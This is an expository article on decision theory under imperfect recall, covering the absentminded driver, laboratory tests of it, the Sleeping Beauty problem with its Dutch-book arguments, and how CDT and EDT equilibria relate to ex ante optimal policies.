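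Aumann and colleagues complained that nobody had yet described an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to asking for an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves. They say they are still confused about the resolution, and that decision theory can't give a sharp answer until someone specifies how the driver reasons and what he can change. Their first paper had nevertheless called commitment to the optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The disagreement is about how the driver should reason on the road. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that 2/3 is the best policy to choose in the bar.

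### Laboratory tests

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods can't make subjects absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent game instead. Two people with identical payoffs each decided at one exit, without knowing which exit it was or whether the other person had already decided. When subjects got a new random partner each time, their behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the plan made in the bar. When the same pairs played repeatedly, one partner learned to exit and the other to drive on. This supports the objection to Gilboa's game, because real pairs found an equilibrium that a single forgetful driver can't use.

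Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, tried to make people forget. They gave 54 students at the University of Arkansas handheld computers, often in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second rounds, a student had to choose "exit" or "stay" on a road map with three payoffs and also match a letter for 10 cents. Each map appeared twice, never in consecutive rounds. The first answer applied to the first exit and the second to the second exit.

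The students then took a memory test, saying whether they had seen each of 16 maps. They averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, excluding the maps from the first and last rounds, compared with 7 expected from guessing. In a final, untimed phase, they planned a single act, "exit" or "stay", for both exits of a map.

| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Best probability of exiting | Exited both times | Exited, then stayed | Stayed, then exited | Stayed both times |
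| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 5, 2 | 1/3 | 51% | 14% | 14% | 22% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 1/4 | 59% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0 | 22% | 14% | 20% | 43% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 0 | 44% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

The first map is Piccione and Rubinstein's problem with 1 added to every payoff. About 65% of the students exited at each showing, compared with 33% under the optimal policy and 56% under the time-consistent one. On this map, 54% planned to stay in the final phase but had ended up at the first exit during the timed rounds, as did 57% on the second map.

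Deck and Sarangi conclude that many subjects were caught in the paradox. But part of the gap between plans and actions comes from the design, because students could vary their answers in the timed rounds but had to plan a single act for both exits. The best such plan for the first map is to stay. A student who planned to stay, but had followed the optimal random policy in the timed rounds, would have left at the first exit a third of the time.

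The last two maps are a bigger problem for that conclusion. On both, the driver should always stay, whether he calculates in the bar or at a junction, and the payoffs on the two maps differ only by 1 throughout. Yet 43% of the students stayed both times on one map and only 18% on the other. Deck and Sarangi suggest that some students may have falsely remembered passing the first exit, but they note that this should have affected every map. Since students exited so often where neither calculation favours it, their exits on the first two maps are weak evidence that they reasoned as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does.

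## Beliefs about where one is, and the decision theory they fit

The absentminded driver has to work out both where he is and what to do, and each answer affects the other. Philosophers usually study the question of where an agent is through a puzzle in which the agent has nothing to decide.

### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows the procedure in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

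The philosopher Adam Elga made the problem famous in 2000 and answered 1/3.

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. So "Monday, tails" and "Tuesday, tails" are equally likely.
2. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the researchers could wait until after that waking to toss the coin. So "Monday, heads" and "Monday, tails" are equally likely.
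3. The three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and heads has probability 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew then that she would wake up whichever way the coin landed, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. Lewis divided the other half equally between the two tails wakings. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday and conditions on that, her credence in heads awkwardly rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping her credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday.

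| | Elga | Lewis | Double halfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Monday, tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday, tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads, once she knows it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last column breaks conditioning, the usual rule for learning from evidence, but there are independent reasons to doubt that the rule applies. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, points out that someone who is sure it is noon and then sees the clock reach 12:01 comes to believe something she had ruled out. Conditioning can't produce that change. Briggs therefore separates beliefs about what the world is like from self-locating beliefs, which are about where or when in the world one is. On this approach, a double halfer applies conditioning only to the first kind. Learning that it is Monday rules out neither heads nor tails, so her credence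 in heads doesn't change.

### Two general rules

Both answers generalise to any decision tree. Suppose the agent follows a known policy and finds itself in an information set I. *Generalised thirding* gives each decision point h in the set the probability

P(h | I) = P(h) / (expected number of visits to I)

where P(h) is the probability, judged before play, of reaching h. *Generalised double halving* instead gives a probability to each complete course of play z that passes through the set at least once:

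P(z | I) = P(z) / P(reaching I at all)

Beauty reaches each of her three possible wakings with probability 1/2, so the expected number of wakings is 3/2, and thirding assigns each waking probability (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. She is certain to wake at least once, so double halving assigns heads probability (1/2)/1 = 1/2. If the researchers instead choose with equal probability between no waking, one waking and two wakings, the expected number of wakings is 1 and the probability of at least one waking is 2/3. Once she wakes, thirding therefore assigns the one-waking plan probability (1/3)/1 = 1/3, while double halving assigns it (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

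Tewolde and colleagues give the rules these names and trace them to Piccione and Rubinstein, who called them "consistency" and "Z-consistency" in 1997. One example in that 1997 work has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty and predates Elga's paper by three years. Piccione and Rubinstein's version of the second rule also divides each course's probability equally among its visits to the set. If the driver tosses a fair coin at each junction, thirding puts him at the first junction with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. Under Z-consistency, the half of his trips that end at the first exit contribute 1/2 to that probability, and the other half, split equally between the two junctions, contribute 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

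Piccione and Rubinstein used the first rule for the driver, but they also called the second reasonable and had no firm view about which is right. They showed that the first rule follows from ordinary conditioning if one treats the time as one more random event. For Beauty, this means starting with four equally likely combinations of coin and day. Being awake rules out heads on Tuesday, which leaves three combinations with probability 1/3 each. A halfer can object that nobody draws a day at random, since both wakings happen if the coin lands tails.

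### One bet, four kinds of Beauty

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that following the second rule can lose money. Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet at every waking that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she gains $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails, an average loss of $0.45.

Whether Sleeping Beauty accepts the bet depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Under CDT she counts only the present bet, while under EDT she counts the loss on tails twice, because she expects to choose the same way at both wakings.

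| | Credence in heads 1/2 | Credence in heads 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.05 | 0.33 × 1.10 − 0.67 × 1 = −0.30 |
| EDT | 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.45 | 0.33 × 1.10 − 0.67 × 2 = −0.97 |

Only the causal halfer accepts. The evidential thirder is right to decline, but she thinks the bet is far worse than it is because she counts tails twice, once in her credence and again in the stakes. The same mistake makes her refuse some good bets. If the prize for heads were $3, always accepting would gain $0.50 on average, but she would value it at 1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $2 ≈ −$0.33.

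To see the pattern, let P(W) be the probability of a possible world W as judged on Sunday, N the number of wakings in that world and X what the bet pays there at each waking. A bet that Beauty accepts every time is profitable on average when

Σ P(W) × N × X > 0.

Briggs shows that two of the four combinations use this test. An evidential halfer counts N in the payoff, because she expects to win or lose X at each of N wakings. A causal thirder counts N in her credences, because she gives more weight to worlds with more wakings. The causal halfer leaves N out, and the evidential thirder includes it twice. On the bet above, the causal halfer will risk losing $1 on tails for any heads prize over $1, and the evidential thirder only for a prize over $4. The other two use the right threshold, $2.

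### The driver again

The same mismatches lead the driver away from his best policy, which is to drive on with probability 2/3. Take EDT with thirding first. If he adopts p at every junction, the expected number of visits is 1 + p. Thirding gives double weight to the trips that end at home or at the motel, and the others are worth 0, so at a junction the policy looks to be worth

[2 × 4p(1 − p) + 2 × p²] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

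Setting the derivative to zero gives 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, so p ≈ 0.53. The formula equals the true average payoff, 4p − 3p², multiplied by 2/(1 + p). The extra factor favours policies that take him past fewer junctions, which is why he exits too often. (This differs from the time-consistent policy of 4/9, which relied on a fixed belief.)

For CDT with double halving, he splits each trip between its junctions, so his credence in the first junction is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. As before, driving on gains him 4 − 3p at the first junction and loses him 3 at the second, and he is content to randomise only if these balance:

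(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − (p/2) × 3 = 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p² = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.74. He drives on too often because he gives too much weight to the first junction, where driving on is better.

CDT with thirding and EDT with double halving both keep him at 2/3.

| | Generalised thirding | Generalised double halving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | p = 2/3, average payoff 1.333 | p ≈ 0.74, average payoff 1.316 |
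| EDT | p ≈ 0.53, average payoff 1.275 | p = 2/3, average payoff 1.333 |

The mismatched drivers lose only a few hundredths a trip, but a bookmaker can choose stakes that make a mismatch much more expensive.

### Dutch books against the mismatched pairs

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the question of belief with a Dutch book against the halfer. Briggs later constructed a similar one against the evidential thirder.

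| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hitchcock: Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock: bet at each waking | +10 | −10, twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs: Sunday bet | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs: bet at each waking | −20 | +5, twice |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Each bet is fair by the victim's own calculation, so she accepts it if a tiny payment is added. In Hitchcock's case, a causal halfer values the waking bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. In Briggs's case, an evidential thirder values it at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0.

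Drawing on an earlier observation by Frank Arntzenius, Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that Hitchcock's bets don't guarantee a loss for every halfer. If Beauty follows EDT, she values the waking bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 and refuses it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer answer in the same way, arguing that CDT is not a suitable decision theory for Beauty's problem.

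Draper and Pust also found a Dutch book that works against Lewis's kind of halfer under either theory. One of its bets is offered after Beauty learns that it is Monday, when only one waking is relevant and EDT and CDT agree. For example, she might accept a Sunday bet that loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails. On Monday, with her credence in heads at 2/3, she would accept a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. Together, the bets lose 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A double halfer refuses the Monday bet.

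A similar trick works against thirders only if the bookmaker offers the second bet on Monday and not on Tuesday, and Beauty doesn't know this. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. On Monday, the bookmaker sells her one that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 1/3, and she ends up 5 poorer either way. If she knows that he makes the second offer only on Monday, she can infer from it that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he makes the offer at every waking, she wins the bet twice on tails and comes out 5 ahead. To rule out the trick, Hitchcock required the bookmaker to sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same loss of memory. Briggs thinks the test should be whether Beauty knows when the offers will come, since a bookmaker could also deceive her by accident.

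If deception is excluded, Briggs proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books. The proof compares such an agent with an imaginary one who bets only once in each possible world, for stakes multiplied by the expected number of wakings. The imaginary agent accepts the corresponding bets, so any Dutch book against the real agent would also work against her. Paul Teller had already shown that an agent like her can't be Dutch-booked if she updates by conditioning. The proof assumes that Beauty is certain she bets the same way at every waking, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin. It also implicitly assumes that she has the same information each time she wakes.

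*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives a more general result for causal theorists. In "additive" games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected payout, as calculated before the game, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. Repeated bets are a simple case, since the payoffs from separate wakings add up. The causal thirder values a bet at Σ P(W) × N × X divided by the expected number of wakings, which is the same whatever she chooses. The driver's payoffs don't add up this way, because what he gains by driving on at the first junction depends on what he does at the second.

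### White rooms and black rooms

A different experiment separates evidential halfers from causal thirders, who otherwise seem equally well off. In Conitzer's (2015) *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of Monday on Tuesday. The colour of her room depends on two fair coins. The first determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and the second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

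She can buy bet 1 on Sunday. It costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin landed "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". The four outcomes are equally likely:

| Monday | Tuesday | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9, twice | −2 |
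| Black | White | −20 | +9, twice | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Both theories recommend bet 1, which gains 1 on average. Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. This rules out the last row, and each remaining row contains exactly one waking in a white room, so thirders and halfers both assign each of these rows a credence of 1/3. Her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" is 2/3. If she follows CDT, she expects bet 2 to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, and she refuses it because it costs 24.

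A follower of EDT also treats her choice as evidence about what she does in the black room. The two colours play the same role in the problem, so if she accepts in the white room, she very probably accepts in the black room too. In the two "opposite" rows she would then gain 9 twice. She values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys the bet in either colour of room and loses 2 for certain.

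Always accepting bet 2 loses 3 on average, but it looks profitable from inside a white room. Conitzer argues that this is because Beauty draws on a biased sample of black rooms. Accepting in a black room loses money only in the last row, and being in a white room rules that row out, so she counts the black-room gains and none of the black-room losses. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, by contrast, the extra bets she counts under EDT belong to wakings she can't tell from the present one, and the halfer's credence compensates for the double counting. Nothing compensates for it here, because white and black rooms are similar but distinguishable. For the same reason, Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case.

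The evidentialist's simplest reply is to deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. Someone who sees Kim treat a person on her left kindly will also expect Kim to be kind to people on her right. A story could remove this evidence, for instance if a brain scan showed that Beauty uses different parts of her brain in rooms of different colours. But the Dutch book only has to work in some version of the story, and another scan could show that colour makes no difference to how she decides. She doesn't need to be certain that her choices in the two rooms match. If she thinks they match with probability c, accepting beats refusing by 12c − 8, so she accepts the bet whenever c is above 2/3.

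Tewolde and colleagues define EDT so that an agent considering a change at one information set supposes that it makes the change at every point in that set but keeps its policy everywhere else. White and black rooms are separate information sets, so this agent refuses bet 2. The restriction makes the theory tractable, but it is hard to justify if an act's value depends on everything the act is evidence for.

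Another response is to doubt that losing money across several days shows irrationality. Conitzer answers that this bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. The bookmaker can sleep and wake alongside her and announce his whole strategy on Sunday, and she will still buy both bets.

The example also works without amnesia, so the evidentialist can't simply blame the loss on that instead. In this version, two women are psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black, and together they suffer the same certain loss. Conitzer is more cautious about this version, because groups of rational agents can do badly together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But those examples usually depend on conflicting preferences, and the twins want exactly the same thing.

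The remaining option is a narrower evidential theory, in which an act counts as evidence about lesions and predictors but not about similar decisions. Conitzer doubts that anyone can make this distinction coherently. The narrower theory would also lose the evidential argument for cooperating with a near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why good bets may not settle what to believe

In the original problem, causal thirders and evidential halfers accept the same bets, so Beauty's winnings can't show whether her credence should be 1/3 or 1/2. The white and black rooms don't settle the question either, since both rules give the same credences in them. If Conitzer's argument succeeds, it supports thirding only indirectly, by giving halfers a reason to abandon EDT, which protects them from Hitchcock's bets.

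Halfers can also question whether a bet repeated on tails measures belief. Suppose someone who is awake throughout is offered an even-money bet on heads, but her stake doubles if the coin lands tails. She should refuse, and her refusal wouldn't show that she doubts the coin is fair. A causal theorist will answer that Beauty's present bet has a single fixed stake. But the halfer can reply that her total loss still depends on how many bets she accepts.

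*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer's vulnerability to a Dutch book doesn't make her irrational, and rejects the alternative suggestion that credences and betting odds differ in such cases. In his paper on additive games, Conitzer also warns that an agent may act strangely for reasons unrelated to her beliefs, and concludes that even the causal thirder's success in those games doesn't necessarily settle the matter.

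One could leave money out and ask which credence is more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If Beauty gives heads a credence of x, her score at each waking is (1 − x)² on heads and x² on tails. Adding up the scores from all her wakings gives an expected total of

0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x²,

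which is lowest at x = 1/3. Averaging over the wakings in each world removes the 2, and the minimum moves to x = 1/2. Briggs argues that causal theorists should care about the total and evidential theorists about the average, so the disagreement about decisions reappears as a disagreement about how to count errors.

Briggs offers one argument for thirding that doesn't depend on decision theory. In a variant by Michael Titelbaum, another coin decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the reverse. If she sees red, she can rule out heads with blue first, which leaves one heads world and two tails worlds, all equally likely. Under double halving, her credence in heads is then 1/3, and it would be the same if she saw blue. A thirder's credence is 1/3 with or without the paper. It seems wrong for a detail unrelated to the coin to change her answer, and real wakings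 almost always differ in some such detail. Some halfers reject this version of their rule. Conitzer describes an alternative that treats the present waking as a random draw from the wakings that actually happen. Seeing red is then certain in the remaining heads world and has probability 1/2 in each tails world, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Some arguments about what Beauty should believe don't involve bets. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams before she wakes and has a credence of 1/2 in heads while dreaming. Ackermans uses only principles that Lewis's followers accept to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should fall below 1/2 when she learns that she has been woken today. The argument needs two further assumptions about her credences in the dream to reach exactly 1/3.

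## The equilibria that follow from each theory under imperfect recall

For the absentminded driver, CDT with thirding and EDT with double halving both support the policy he would have chosen in the bar. More generally, whenever a single agent faces a decision tree, the ex ante optimal policy passes each theory's test. But worse policies can also pass, and more of them pass the causal test than the evidential one.

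### Two tests for a policy

Suppose an agent is following some policy and finds itself in information set I. If it reasons causally, it considers doing an act a just once, at whichever point it is at now, and expects to follow its policy at every other visit, including other visits to I. With generalised thirding, the causal value of the act is

CV(a) = Σ [P(h) / N] × u(h, a)

Here h ranges over the decision points in I, P(h) is the probability before play that the policy leads to h, and N is the expected number of visits to I. The term u(h, a) is the expected utility of doing a at h and following the policy from then on. A policy is a *CDT equilibrium* if, at every information set it might reach, each act it might choose has the highest causal value available.

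If the agent reasons evidentially, it supposes that it makes the same change at every point in I and keeps to its policy at all other information sets. It may also change to a lottery d over acts. With generalised double halving, the value of d is

V(d) = Σ [P(z | d) / P(I)] × u(z)

This sum runs over the complete courses of play z that pass through I. P(z | d) is the probability of z if the agent uses d throughout I, and P(I) is the probability of reaching I. A policy is an *EDT equilibrium* if, at every information set it might reach, no lottery has a higher value than the one the policy prescribes.

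The evidential test must include lotteries over acts. Suppose the absentminded patient, who needs exactly one pill, always skips. Switching to always taking a pill would gain her nothing, but taking one with probability 1/2 at each of the two visits would raise her expected utility from 0 to 1/2. The causal test can be limited to single acts, because the causal value of a lottery is the average of the values of its acts. This test also rules out always skipping, since taking a pill at this visit and skipping at the other would give her exactly one.

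These definitions come from the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues. The causal test is the modified multiself test of Piccione and Rubinstein.

### Expected utility as a polynomial

Both tests apply to an agent in the middle of play, whereas ex ante optimality concerns the whole policy. To compare them, write U for the policy's expected utility judged before play. The probability of any course of play is the product of the probabilities of the acts and chance events along it, and U is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the payoff at the end. So U is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts. If the original driver drives on with probability x and exits with probability e, then

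U = 4xe + x².

The square appears because one trip can use the same probability twice.

Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues show that one can build a decision problem for any polynomial of this kind. Suppose we want U = 5LRX + RY, where L, R, X and Y are the probabilities of acts. A chance move first picks one of the two terms with equal probability. The agent then faces one decision for each letter in that term, and receives a payoff only if it chooses the corresponding act every time. The payoffs are 10 for the first term and 2 for the second, twice the coefficients, because each term comes up half the time.

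Decision problems with imperfect recall can therefore be as hard to solve exactly as polynomial equations. In one example from the literature, the agent has a single information set and two acts, and choosing one of them with probability x gives expected utility U = x + x² − (16/3)x⁶. The best x is about 0.584, but it cannot be written exactly using whole numbers, arithmetic and roots. This x is also the only equilibrium under either theory.

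### Causal values as slopes

Now raise the probability of act a by a tiny amount at every point in I, and ask how fast U changes. By the product rule of calculus, each place where a occurs in a course of play contributes a separate term. The term for decision point h is the probability of getting to h, times the expected utility of doing a there and following the policy afterwards. Adding these terms gives

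∂U/∂a = Σ P(h) × u(h, a) = N × CV(a).

So the partial derivative of U with respect to an act's probability is the act's causal value times the expected number of visits. For the original driver, ∂U/∂x = 4e + 2x and ∂U/∂e = 4x. At his best policy, x = 2/3, both derivatives equal 8/3. He expects to visit 5/3 junctions, so each act has a causal value of (8/3)/(5/3) = 8/5, the same as in the earlier calculation.

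A derivative can measure causal value even though it describes a change at every point in the information set, because the effect of a small change at every point is, to first order, the sum of the effects of making that change at each point alone. If the driver shifts his probabilities by a small ε, the chance that the shift makes a difference at both junctions on one trip is of order ε², which is negligible next to ε.

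Because the probabilities at an information set add up to 1, the agent can raise one only by lowering another. A small shift from act b to act a raises U, to first order, if a has the larger derivative, and therefore the larger causal value. No small shift does so exactly when all the acts in use at an information set share the highest derivative there. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for maximising a function under constraints. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the CDT equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy them. (At an information set that the policy never reaches, all the derivatives are zero and the conditions hold automatically.)

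Every maximum of U satisfies the KKT conditions, but so do some other points, such as interior minima, where the slope is also zero.

### The evidential test as a partial maximum

The evidential test has a simpler translation. The agent's first arrival at I depends only on chance and on what it does at other information sets, so P(I) doesn't depend on d. Courses of play that miss I also keep their probabilities. Therefore

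U = P(I) × V(d) + a constant,

and the lottery with the highest evidential value is the one that maximises U with the policy fixed at all other information sets. A policy is an EDT equilibrium exactly when it does this at every information set. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, use this property as the definition.

If there is only one information set, nothing else is held fixed, so the EDT equilibria are the ex ante optimal policies. The original driver, for example, is certain to reach a junction, so P(I) = 1 and the constant is zero. An evidential double halver therefore values the trip at 4/3 both in the bar and on the road, whereas a causal thirder's value rises to 8/5 on the road.

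The translation depends on double halving. Thirding divides by the expected number of visits, which changes with d, so the evidential thirder chose d = 0.53.

### From the best policy to CDT equilibrium

We can now prove that every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

The first half is immediate. If no change of policy raises U, then no change confined to one information set raises it.

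For the second half, suppose a policy is not a CDT equilibrium. Then at some information set it may choose act b even though act a's causal value is higher by g. Shifting a small probability ε from b to a at every point in that set changes U by ε × N × g plus a remainder of order ε². For small enough ε, the gain outweighs any loss from the remainder, so a change at one information set raises U and the policy is not an EDT equilibrium either.

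Some policy always maximises U, because U is continuous and the possible policies form a closed and bounded set. A single agent therefore always has at least one equilibrium of each kind. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extend the modified multiself approach to several players and find that equilibria of this sort still always exist.

Tewolde and colleagues credit the chain to a 2022 working paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* A *de se* choice is one that an agent makes from its own position in the tree, using its beliefs about where it is. The chain implies that such choices can be reasonable ex ante, in that under either theory an agent who starts with the best policy never finds a reason to abandon it, as long as its beliefs follow the matching rule.

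### When each information set comes up only once

The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if there is no absentmindedness. Each course of play then passes through an information set at most once, so the expected number of visits equals the probability of reaching the set, and thirding and double halving give the same beliefs. Changing one's act at every point in the set also has the same effect as changing it only at the current point, because no other point in the set lies on the same course. No term of the polynomial contains two probabilities from the same information set, so U is linear in each set's probabilities, and a small change in some direction increases U exactly when a large one does.

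This doesn't make every equilibrium a good policy. Let the patient know the time of day but forget in the evening whether she has had her pill. If she takes one with probability m in the morning and v in the evening, then

U = m(1 − v) + (1 − m)v.

"Morning only" and "evening only" are both equilibria worth 1, but m = v = 1/2 is also an equilibrium and is worth only 1/2. If she will toss a coin in the evening, her chance of ending up with exactly one pill is 1/2 whatever she does in the morning, and likewise for the evening if she tosses a coin in the morning. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example without randomising. The agent chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Choosing right both times is best, but choosing left both times is also an equilibrium because she can't do better by changing only one of the choices.

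With perfect recall, by contrast, a policy is optimal if the agent can't gain by changing its act at any one information set, including those the policy never reaches, given sensible beliefs there. Neither equilibrium definition imposes this condition at unreached sets.

### A driver who always leaves too early

With absentmindedness, the causal test can accept policies that the evidential test rejects. Consider a driver who gets 0.1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 1 if he passes both. With p as the probability of driving on,

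U = 0.1(1 − p) + p².

He should obviously always drive on.

| Policy p | Credence in the first junction | Exit now | Drive on now | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth columns show causal values. If his policy is always to exit, he knows that he is at the first junction. Driving on just this once would take him to the second junction, where he would exit and get 0, so he prefers to exit now and get 0.1. "Always exit" is therefore a CDT equilibrium, although it gets him only a tenth of what he could get.

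In the row for p = 0.05, the two acts tie, so this policy is also a CDT equilibrium, even though it has the lowest expected utility of any policy he could follow. The slope of U, 2p − 0.1, is zero at this point because U has its minimum there.

Under EDT, p = 1 is the only equilibrium. A driver who has always exited would see that he would get 1 by driving on at both junctions. He wouldn't discover this by considering only small changes, because moving from 0 to p changes U by p² − 0.1p, which is negative for p between 0 and 0.1.

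Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe a driver who faces three identical junctions and gets 6 if he exits at the third and 0 otherwise. If he drives on with probability x and exits with probability e at each junction, his expected payoff is U = 6x²e. His best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 8/9. But "always exit" is again a CDT equilibrium, worth 0, because driving on at only one junction takes him to the second exit, and he would have to drive on at two to reach the third.

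### Choices that have to change together

All these drivers have a single information set, so EDT finds the best policy for them. The 2023 paper adds a second information set. The agent chooses L, C or R at the first and X or Y at the second. If it chooses L, it faces the first choice again without remembering having made it. Choosing L, then R, then X gives a utility of 5, choosing R and then Y gives 1, and every other sequence gives 0. The result is the earlier polynomial, U = 5LRX + RY.

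The policy (C, X), which always picks C at the first information set and X at the second, is worth 0. Changing to R once would lead to X and a payoff of 0. Changing to L once would lead back to the same choice, where the agent would pick C and again get 0. So (C, X) is a CDT equilibrium. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because with X fixed the agent could choose L and R with probability 1/2 each, which is worth 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/4.

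The policy (R, Y) has an expected utility of 1. With Y fixed, U equals the probability of R, so the agent should always choose R. With R fixed, X gives 0 and Y gives 1, so the agent should choose Y. (R, Y) is therefore an EDT equilibrium, although the mixture of L and R followed by X has an expected utility of 5/4. To reach that better policy, the agent has to change its choices at both information sets. Changing only the first lowers its expected utility to 1/2, and changing only the second lowers it to 0.

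Working through the first-order conditions turns up one more equilibrium, and the full list is:

| First choice | Second choice | U | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | Ex ante optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| L 1/5, R 4/5 | X 1/4, Y 3/4 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| R | Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L 1/2, R 1/2 | X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The policy (R, X) isn't on the list, but it shows how differently the two theories can value the same switch. A causal agent following this policy assigns a value of 5 to switching to L, because it expects to choose R at the next visit and then X. But no policy can prescribe L on the first visit and R on the second, so the agent could never plan to get that 5. An evidential agent assigns the switch a value of 0, because it expects to choose L both times. The causal estimate is much too high, but it correctly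 indicates that the agent should choose L more often.

The bad equilibria disappear if a coin makes the second choice. Then U = 2.5LR + 0.5R, and the only CDT equilibrium chooses L with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.6, which is also optimal. (The caption to the paper's plot of this variant gives the two numbers the other way round.)

### How much these failures count against each theory

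A causal theorist can defend the driver who always exits. Given that he will exit at the next junction, driving on now would leave him 0.1 worse off. His mistake, if he made one, was to arrive with such a poor policy, and Aumann and colleagues would tell him to coordinate his acts at the planning stage. The equilibrium at p = 0.05 is the worst policy, but the driver is unlikely to stay there because it is unstable. If he becomes slightly more inclined to drive on, driving on looks better, and further deliberation leads him to p = 1. If he becomes slightly less inclined, it leads him to "always exit".

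"Always exit" cannot be dismissed as unstable, because deliberation that starts near it leads back to it. The driver is stuck there in the same way as the agent facing Skyrms's nice demon. One could tell him to pick the CDT equilibrium with the highest expected utility, but by the chain that is always the ex ante optimal policy, so he could have found it by maximising U directly, without causal reasoning.

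The same goes for telling an evidential agent to pick the best EDT equilibrium. An evidentialist might instead drop the definition's restriction to a single information set, since, as Conitzer observes, her decision will generally also be evidence about what she does at similar ones. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the two forgotten choices, an agent who took going right now as evidence that she goes right on the other occasion could escape the equilibrium of going left both times. But it is hard to see why choosing L over R should be evidence about the choice between X and Y, which are acts of a different kind. This wider use of evidence also cost Beauty money in the white and black rooms.

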